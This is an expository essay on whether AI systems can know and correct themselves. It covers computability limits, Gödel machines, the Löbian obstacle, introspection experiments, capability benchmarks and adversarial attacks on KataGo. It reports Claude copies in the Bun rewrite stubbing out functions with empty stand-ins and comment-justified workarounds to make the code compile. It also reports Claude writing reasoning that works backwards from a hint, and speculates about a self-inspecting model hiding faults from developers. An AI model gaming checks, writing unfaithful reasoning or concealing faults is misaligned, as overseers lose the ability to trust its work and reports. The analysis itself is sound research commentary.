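It might seem that no program could contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The logician Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938 shows that this is wrong. The trick is to use one piece of text in two ways, as in this instruction:

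Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself. In general, for any computable procedure g that takes a program's description and an input y, there is a program e such that

e(y) = g(e, y) for every y.

The program e does what g would do if given e's description. For example, if g counts the lines in a program, e counts its own lines.

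Kleene's theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text, but having the text doesn't mean understanding it. A woman with a printout of her genome has an accurate description of part of herself but may learn nothing from it. Similarly, a language model that obtained its own weights would be in much the same position as the engineers who already have them.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953, limits what anyone can learn from a program's text. If a question about input-output behaviour has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no general procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can do this for all programs.

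Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program ever neglects base rates. To find out whether a program P finishes, someone could write a new program that runs P and, once P finishes, makes a medical estimate that ignores the base rate. This new program neglects base rates if and only if P finishes. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

Rice's theorem does not rule out answering the question for a particular program or a restricted class of programs, or using a procedure that sometimes gives up. Strictly, it does not apply to a single forward pass, which always ends after a fixed number of steps. In principle, someone could check a language model on every possible text up to its maximum length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, so in practice anyone who wants to know how a model behaves in general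 must understand something about how it works.

### Limits on self-prediction

Kleene's theorem concerns a program's fixed description, but self-knowledge could also include a system's running state. A memory of N bits can be in any of 2^N states. Any smaller part of that memory has fewer possible states, so it cannot distinguish all 2^N. The system can keep a summary of its state or examine one region at a time, but it cannot keep a complete live record of its state in part of its memory.

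Predicting one's own actions completely runs into another obstacle. If a machine prints "left" or "right", and its rule is to predict which it will print and then print the other, its prediction will always be wrong. A machine without this rule still can't predict its next answer by simulating itself in full, because the simulated machine must run a simulation too, and the process never ends.

These limits still allow a lot of partial prediction. A chess player can know that she tends to play too cautiously, and adjust, without being able to predict her every move. *Looking Inward* reports that language models could predict their own behaviour better than another model could on simple tasks, but that the same approach failed on more complex ones. Those more complex tasks are still well within what the theorems allow.

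### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program that would correct itself only when it could prove the correction was worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines*, the program's starting software includes an ordinary problem solver and a *proof searcher*. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, all of the initial code and a goal, such as earning as much reward as possible over the machine's lifetime. According to *2006* (2007), the machine can contain axioms about its own software without circularity, and the axioms can also include whatever is known about the environment.

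The searcher tries out pairs, each made up of a proposed proof and a proposed new program. It switches to the new program when it has a proof that

expected reward if it switches now > expected reward if it keeps searching.

The right-hand side includes the value of better rewrites the machine might find later, so the machine does not accept a small improvement when it would do better to wait. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite *globally optimal*. The machine may even replace the proof searcher.

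The machine described in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) is the purest theoretical case of insight without speed or breadth. Its initial problem solver can be poor, but the machine has a correct description of all its code and is allowed to change any of it.

The guarantee applies only to rewrites that the machine can prove useful from its axioms, and it might never find one. The search may also take far too long, even though it is efficient in a technical sense. Schmidhuber suggests using the mathematician Leonid Levin's universal search, which gives a program of length n bits roughly 1/2^n of the running time. A proof method 50 bits long, about six typed characters, might take one second to run by itself but about 36 million years to turn up in the search. *Gödel Machines* replies that the machine can reduce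 such delays by rewriting itself, provided that it can prove the speed-up useful, but the original searcher would have to find that proof first.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles* adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. This is true if "find" means "prove from the same axioms". But human engineers mostly improve software by testing changes they expect to help, without proofs. An improvement can be real and well supported by tests without being provable.

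### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that requires proof before it acts has a further difficulty when it designs a successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same system. It does not know which actions the successor will consider, so it would like to prove that whenever T proves an action is safe, the action is safe.

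*Löb's theorem* of 1955 makes this impossible in any useful case. For a system T of the usual kind, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. Let P be the claim that a particular action is safe. The agent can prove that its successor would be right about this action only if it can already prove the action safe. To approve the successor for all actions in advance, it would have to prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

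Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system if T can prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor would have to choose an even weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Attempts to avoid the obstacle can lead to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, on any day it likes, and fully trusts its successors. On the first day it reasons that a successor will press the button, so it doesn't need to. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

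The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that insist on a general proof in advance. An agent can instead prove that one new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, or test a successor on a million cases and accept a small risk. People trust their future selves without a proof, and they still improve even though they are sometimes wrong.

Hofstadter's view of Gödel's theorem also fits the other results. In a passage in the Rutgers collection, he says he sees no obstacle in the theorem to understanding how minds work. He distinguishes understanding the general principles of brains, as people understand those of car engines, from understanding a single brain in every detail, especially one's own. To repair a fault in itself, an agent needs more than general principles, since it must find the fault, but it needs far less than every detail.

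### Whether language models could introspect better than people

In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that language models may be capable of genuine introspection and might even be better at it than humans. They reject five objections: that the training data offers no direct route to self-knowledge, that a model's knowledge is static while mental states change, that reinforcement learning (training by reward) distorts what models report about themselves, that models deny having inner experience, and that models merely imitate language.

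The weaker objections rest on a model's fixed knowledge and its denials of inner experience. Fixed knowledge does not rule out a report on a changing state, because a model's hidden states change even though its weights do not. A denial of inner experience proves little, as would a claim to have it, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves.

Cappelen and Dever's boldest proposal is that models' superior processing and pattern recognition could give them better theories of mind than people have, and so make them more reliable introspectors. This is another form of the argument that insight is linked to speed and breadth. A better theory of mind would help a model explain its own behaviour, but it would also help an outsider with the same theory and transcript, much as the women in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment predicted the effects of a file they had never read. The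 model might therefore come to know itself better than people know themselves without having any privileged access to its own mind.

The objection about training data is harder to dismiss. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that a model may be unable to work out introspective results from statistical patterns in text. When a person writes "I'm confused", the words often reflect that person's confusion. A model trained to predict the text learns when people write such things, and consulting its own state helps only if that state happens to help predict what the person wrote.

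Later training could change this. Developers can reward a model for accurately stating how likely its answer is to be right, because they can check the answer. A reader commenting on the essay wonders whether a model trained to notice when it is confused would get better at introspection, or only at judging whether a human would be confused in the same situation. An experimenter could tell which by using questions that are easy for people but hard for the model.

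A model's fluent description of itself is not enough to settle this question. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* argues that a model's account of how it wrote a "creative" text is not a valid example of introspection. In summer 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. Its answer was a better memory of past conversations and a better grasp of ambiguity and emotion. They give this answer little weight because language models will also say they are hungry.

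### Hyper-introspection

Tools might achieve what introspection cannot. A model capable of *hyper-introspection* could examine its own weights, hidden states and attention patterns (which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones), trace a mistake to the part of the network or training data responsible, and then propose or make a repair. In this report's terms, that combines external self-study with self-correction.

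Better self-inspection would not by itself give a model permission to edit itself or make it inclined to do so. An operator could let a model read its weights without letting it change them, or could require a person to approve any repairs it proposed.

A model that understood its own weights better than its developers did could be harder to supervise. It could help them find faults, but it could also hide faults from them. If developers rewarded it for reports that made its inner workings look harmless, they might teach it to write such reports whether or not they were accurate. But a model that nobody understands is also hard to supervise, so refusing to develop tools that give a model this understanding has a drawback too. Researchers may not face the choice soon, because even small networks are difficult to understand from their weights.

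### Which faults an agent would repair

An agent that could find and change any of its parts would still have to decide which of them were faulty. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would repair what it considered flaws, which might not be what people consider flaws. They point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined does not necessarily become kinder, and may become more dangerous. They also describe an AI that starts out with something like human curiosity and, on reflection, might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. The AI would consider this a repair, but someone who valued curiosity would think the AI had lost something.

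An agent's ability to correct itself is therefore separate from the standard it uses to judge what is correct. In the example of the 100 problems, an agent with a faulty answer key could edit itself at will, but it would use this ability to preserve its mistake.

Agents are more likely to agree about faults in reasoning than about faults in goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate beliefs, so agents with very different goals would all have a reason to stop neglecting base rates once they noticed they were doing it. But an agent normally judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI that does not already prefer humane values is very unlikely to give itself such values.

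Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that AIs by default lack all of the motivational machinery that sometimes leads people to resolve inner conflicts in favour of kindness. This is more open to dispute, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people should behave, and may acquire some human-like standards from it. If a model regarded cruelty as a fault in itself, greater insight would help it become less cruel. Their argument does not rule this out, but it implies that insight alone would not lead a model to regard cruelty that way.

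### Whether unlimited self-modification threatens identity

An agent could also edit the part of itself that judges what counts as a fault. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that such extreme self-modification may undermine the system's identity. Something has to stay fixed for a change to count as a change to the same system. Perrier calls this fixed structure a *supplement*, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

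His formal argument uses three operators, which are rules that turn one state of a system into another. U updates the system, D marks the differences between its parts, and R produces the system's representation of itself. Perrier asks whether the order of U and D matters, and measures this with the *commutator*

[U, D] = UD − DU.

Suppose a system has two parts, containing the numbers a and b, and D marks them by multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 2. If an update U triples the first part, applying D and U in either order gives (3a, 2b), so their commutator is zero. The update changes the system but preserves the distinction between its parts. If U instead swaps the two parts, marking after the swap gives (b, 2a) and marking before it gives (2b, a), so the commutator is not zero.

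Perrier proves that if R is built from D and from things that U leaves unchanged, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. A disturbance to the system's distinctions therefore usually spreads to its picture of itself, unless the terms cancel. In *weak* self-modification, some structure survives all three operators and can serve as the system's identity, whereas *strong* self-modification generally leaves no such structure. Perrier argues that a superintelligence able to modify every part of itself would fall into the strong category, so its identity would depend on which structure an observer chose to treat as fixed.

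The small example suggests that his condition for strong self-modification is too easy to meet. Swapping two parts meets it and leaves no structure that could secure identity in his sense, yet a second swap restores the original system exactly. Few people would say that the system had lost its identity in between, so the formal result needs a further argument to connect it with the ordinary idea of identity.

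Perrier himself says existing self-modifying systems fall short of the strong kind because each leaves part of its evaluative or representational structure fixed. He also notes that ordinary software gets its identity from outside, through version records and similar controls. An agent that repaired one fault at a time could rely on the same controls. It could keep a copy of its earlier version, compare the two after each change, and restore the old one if the repair made things worse.

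## What speed and breadth look like in existing systems

Working AI systems provide plenty of evidence about speed and breadth, although one of the best-known figures measures neither. They provide much less evidence about insight, because the usual tests don't require it.

### How fast one copy works

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's language model Claude to translate Bun, a popular set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that the translation passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

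On that estimate the work went about 33 times faster, but much of the gain came from running many copies of Claude at once. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to copies of Claude and collect the results. At most four workflows ran at once, with 16 copies in each. If all 64 copies had been busy throughout, they would have put in 704 days of work, compared with 1,095 for three engineers over a year. Each copy would then have done only about 1.6 times as much per calendar day as an engineer. Since an engineer works about 1,800 hours a year, each copy would have done about a third as much per working hour as an engineer.

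That last figure is probably too low, since the copies were not always busy and many of them were checking rather than writing. When they repaired errors, for example, one copy wrote each fix, two looked for faults in it and a fourth applied their corrections. A single copy certainly writes code faster than a person. At its peak the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute, or 20 per copy. At that rate, it would have taken 13 hours to write the million or so lines that the translation added.

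Most of the 11 days were spent getting the code to work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the first draft took about two days, and none of it ran. The copies then had to fix about 16,000 compilation errors, get the program to start, and work through the failing tests. Each stage depended on the one before, and one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes. As Amdahl's law predicts, writing the draft faster could not have shortened this later work.

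Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. The task also suited a machine unusually well, because Bun already had a test suite of more than a million checks that the copies could run on the new code. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed.

When Sumner asked the copies to make the code compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner noticed and added a rule against this to the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The fix changed the instructions but not the model's weights, so copies without the rule might well do the same thing again.

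Direct measurements of how fast one system works are harder to find. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. METR doesn't publish exact times, which vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with roughly 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those times come from OpenAI's own simulations and don't include a comparison with people.

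### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known figure, the *time horizon*, is in hours and minutes but does not measure an AI's speed. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

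P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If b is 1 and h is two hours, the agent succeeds on about 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks.

The formula doesn't include the time the agent takes. Suppose two agents both succeed half the time on tasks that take people two hours, but one finishes in ten minutes and the other takes a day. Both have a two-hour horizon, as long as the slower agent stays within the test's limits. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate.

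Running more copies of a model doesn't raise its time horizon either. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or copies could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

An agent can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others that take people just as long. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra tries would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results. Some of the tasks it always failed may resemble the flawed problems in the earlier example of repeated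 tries, though a handful of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible.

The figures are also uncertain. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its model, recent systems' horizons fell by up to 20 percent, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon measured on software is also weak evidence about breadth. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other fields and found similar growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

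### Ten domains of ability

Measuring breadth requires a list of fields and a standard to meet in each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, for a maximum score of 100.

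| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The speed domain covers only simple tasks, such as copying text, multiplying small numbers or reacting to a picture, so it does not measure how long a system needs for a hard problem. Both models earned their three points for reading, writing and arithmetic. They scored zero on the other seven tests, several of which need images, sound or a mouse.

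None of the ten domains measures insight. Long-term memory storage is perhaps the closest, because learning from experience requires a lasting change in the system, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module which keeps adjusting the weights might do this. But a system could store yesterday's conversation without being able to find a fault and remove it. The reasoning domain includes a test in which a system must discover a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback on whether each choice was right. To pass, it has to change its view of the cards, but it needs no knowledge of its own components. A system could therefore score 100 and still have no way to find the causes of its mistakes.

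The omission probably comes from the human tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad human abilities behind the ten domains, including six physical or sensory ones that Hendrycks and colleagues left out. None of the 16 concerns access to the inner workings of one's own mind, which people lack and psychologists therefore had little reason to test. Hendrycks and colleagues do describe a "recursive AI" that could do AI research from start to finish without human help, but they treat it as a separate kind of system that might arrive before or after AGI.

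Other researchers object to the way the scores add up. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 percent on speed and nothing on memory storage still earns nine points for speed, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. The choice of formula makes a large difference. Multiplying the scores together and taking the tenth root would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total can hide a crippling weakness and recommend publishing the whole profile.

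These scores are also more than a year out of date. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page had no scores for any model after GPT-5. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a more current index of general capability. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. But the index gives each model a single number, so it can't show which abilities improved.

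### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must find out for themselves what each action does and what they are supposed to achieve. People with no preparation can solve all of the games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level earns

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1 percent for that level, so a low score may reflect clumsy success as well as failure. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent.

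GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the official version of these games, although OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported 38.3 percent when it kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI calls the gain a tripling, but these figures imply a nearly fivefold increase, so they may come from different sets of games. Here too, people rather than the model itself changed the conditions that held it back.

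GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, shows an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent with this software and 35.2 percent without it. In games that both set-ups solved, runs with the software took less than a third of the time.

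News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different set-ups. It isn't obvious which set-up is fairer. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. His rule seems reasonable for measuring what a customer's system can do, but someone who wants to know what the model can do with only a few notes would prefer the lower score.

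High scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games may not carry over to similar games. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports much smaller gains on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8. The researcher who runs Witness thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar puzzles, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

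ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the games do not test insight. In another set-up, Astra could write code, and it built a separate program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra could use the program to correct its picture of the game, but not to correct the components that had produced the wrong prediction.

### KataGo and the circular groups

The clearest case of superhuman skill alongside an uncorrected flaw comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go far better than human professionals. It combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that looks ahead. The number of *visits* is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before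 each move.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Human amateurs can defeat this program, but it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
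| Before retraining, original attacker | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Before retraining, original attacker | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| After retraining, original attacker | 1 | 118 of 2,000 |
| After retraining, original attacker | 600 | 0 of 400 |
| After more retraining, new attacker (2024) | 65,536 | 56 percent |

KataGo avoided defeat in only 27 of 1,000 games even when it examined 4,096 times as many positions. The search relies on the network to judge each position, and the network misjudges rings of stones, so examining more positions often repeats the mistake. A deep enough search can still find the capture itself, so extra search helps somewhat, unlike in the example where a flaw left no chance of a right answer.

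KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The original attacker then won only about 6 percent of games against the retrained program at one visit, and none at 600. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it beat the retrained program too. It used the same trick, but with the ring halfway along one side of the board instead of in a corner. They had been able to patch by hand a different weakness, which involved passing.

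In February 2024 the developer added positions from two more attackers to KataGo's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 56 percent of games against KataGo even at 65,536 visits. The original attacker had won much more often, so the retraining had probably made such attacks harder, but KataGo still did not evaluate rings correctly in general.

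KataGo could not find this flaw itself, because it receives only a board position, with no description of its own network, and produces only moves and estimates. People built the attackers, recognised the pattern in the defeats and chose new training positions. Training mainly by playing against itself may also have helped to hide the flaw. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither will attack it, and their games will not reveal the mistake. The agent with the faulty answer key had much the same problem.

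KataGo does correct itself in a broader sense if the training process counts as part of it, since training changes the weights in response to lost games. But training corrected only the faults that KataGo's own games exposed. An outside opponent had to expose this one, and even then KataGo could not generalise from one shape of ring to the next.

KataGo's designers never meant it to inspect itself, however, so it is unsurprising that it doesn't. It also plays only Go, and the argument that breadth leads to insight relies on skills KataGo lacks, such as programming and neural network research. KataGo shows that an AI can be superhumanly skilled without insight, but not that this is typical. It is weak evidence about language models, which can write programs and answer questions about themselves.

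## Experiments on whether models can predict and explain their own behaviour

When a language model answers questions about itself, researchers can check its answers against measurements of what it does. A correct answer may come from a hidden state active while the model answers, from information about itself that training stored in its weights, or from general knowledge that any other system could have.

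### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out the steps. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns in the hidden states that stand for recognisable concepts, and traced how some features affect others.

The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum roughly, and the other works out the last digit exactly. Since 6 and 9 make 15, the last digit must be 5. If the rough estimate puts the sum in the nineties, only 95 fits both.

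When someone asks Claude how it added two numbers, it describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to add on its own. Its account therefore seems to be stored knowledge of how people add rather than of how Claude does. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects made a similar mistake when they explained their choices using shared beliefs about cause and effect.

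Claude may have taken the question as a request to justify the sum, just as a pupil who knows by heart that 36 and 59 make 95 might write out the carrying if a teacher asked for her working. That would make the answer more excusable, but it still wouldn't describe what happened inside the model. The tracing is also uncertain, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts and can introduce errors. The result also covers only one kind of sum in one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

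### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. There is more reason to trust these steps than an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads them as it goes and they can affect the answer. But the model may reach its answer in some other way and write down steps that merely look convincing.

Anthropic found examples of both in Claude. When the model had to work out the square root of 0.64, its written steps were accurate, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes said it had done a calculation of which they could find no trace. (This does not prove that there was none, given how much their method misses.)

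The researchers also gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard problem, and it sometimes worked backwards from the hint. For example, if the last step is to multiply some value by 5 and the hint says the answer is 4, a model that works backwards will write 0.8 for the value, whatever the correct value is. Someone reading the steps would think the answer came from the calculation, when it came from the hint.

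These are case studies, so they don't show how often a model's written reasoning leaves out the real causes of its decisions. Li says many studies have found that such reasoning isn't guaranteed to reflect how a model decides. But Li also cites an OpenAI paper suggesting that larger models with longer written reasoning are easier to monitor.

### Predicting one's own answers

Asking a model what it would do avoids some of these problems, since researchers can check the answer by running the model. *Looking Inward*, by Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues, uses questions of this kind. In one, the researchers show a model the unfinished phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and ask what the second letter of its continuation would be. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also ask whether the next number it gave would be even, or whether it would choose the more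 wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to answer without writing any reasoning first.

At first, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of facts about the first. They tested both on kinds of text that were absent from the training.

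| Model being predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain these results. A shortage of examples can't explain them either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

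Two further results suggest that the models were using a current state rather than stored facts. The first concerns how often a model gives each answer. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70 percent of the time. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, not these frequencies. Yet on a task of this kind, the average error in Llama's predicted frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained to predict itself, compared with 21.3 after it was trained to predict another model.

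For the second result, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. They then asked it to predict its answers in cases where its behaviour had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. A model that relied on stored facts about itself should have matched its old behaviour more often.

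Binder and colleagues think the model may simulate itself, first working out "Fuji" internally and then reading off the second letter. The model would then be using a current state, but this would give it access to the answer it was about to give, not to the process that produced it. Self-simulation would also explain why the trained models failed when the answer was long. They could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or even the length of their response, perhaps because a single forward pass can't simulate so much text.

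The advantage also disappeared in a test that is relevant to the hints in Claude's written reasoning. Llama and GPT-4o each predicted whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent. Llama could predict something about how it responds to pressure, but another model could learn to do so just as well.

### Comparison with a near-twin

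The two models in each pair also differed in their habits, which could explain the advantage without introspection. Suppose a woman guesses that a stranger asked to name an animal will say "cat", because it is the first animal that occurs to her. Her guess would match her own answer more often than the stranger's, even if she had given no thought to her own mind. Llama's guesses and answers may likewise agree because the same habits produce both. To rule this out, the experiment should use a second model with almost the same habits as the first.

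Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison with 21 openly available models, which had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences that differed slightly, such that one was grammatical and the other was not. They measured the model's preference directly, as

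D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its replies should follow its own D more closely than they follow the D of a near-twin.

Most models were good at picking the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their replies or by the probabilities they assigned, but their replies matched their own probabilities only weakly. On the 294 pairs that divided the models enough to be useful, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers had allowed for similarity, the replies matched the model's own probabilities no better than another model's. A second experiment, in which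 models chose the better next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences with no right answer for the models to agree on.

When a model answers a question about grammar, it seems to draw on what it has learned about grammar and not on the probabilities that guide its own writing. The two seem to have little to do with each other, much as a person can recite the rule against split infinitives and still split them regularly.

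However, the near-twin comparison could easily miss real self-access. Suppose two twins' values of D correlate at 0.95, and the first twin's replies correlate at 0.25 with its own D only because they draw on it. Those replies will then correlate at about 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24 with the other twin's D, a difference of only 0.01. The comparison with less similar models allows for a larger difference, but it showed no effect either.

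The results also conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues tested models without special training, and Binder's models also predicted their own behaviour poorly until they were trained to do it. Both sets of results fit the view that models don't ordinarily introspect but can sometimes learn to. Neither experiment shows whether a trained model would still predict its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model with the same training could.

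### The dispute over temperature

Another disagreement concerns a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly a program picks each token. It affects how the program turns the network's score for each token, s(i), into a probability:

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens j. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has an 88 percent chance at a temperature of 0.5 but only a 66 percent chance at 1.5. A high temperature therefore makes unusual choices more common.

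In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Gemini judged the temperature low at 0.5, where it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and high at 1.5, where it wrote about hordes stampeding for love.

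Comșa and Shanahan count Gemini's report of its temperature as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence it wrote, and the sentence affected the report. They contrast this with Gemini's claim that it had read a poem aloud several times while writing it. Gemini can't read aloud, and nothing suggests that any internal process led to that claim. Comșa and Shanahan say Gemini sometimes misjudged its temperature, and they do not claim that it is good at this.

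Song and colleagues, whose paper ties introspection to the amount of computation required, reply with an example. A researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is correct and his body heat caused it, but he has not introspected.

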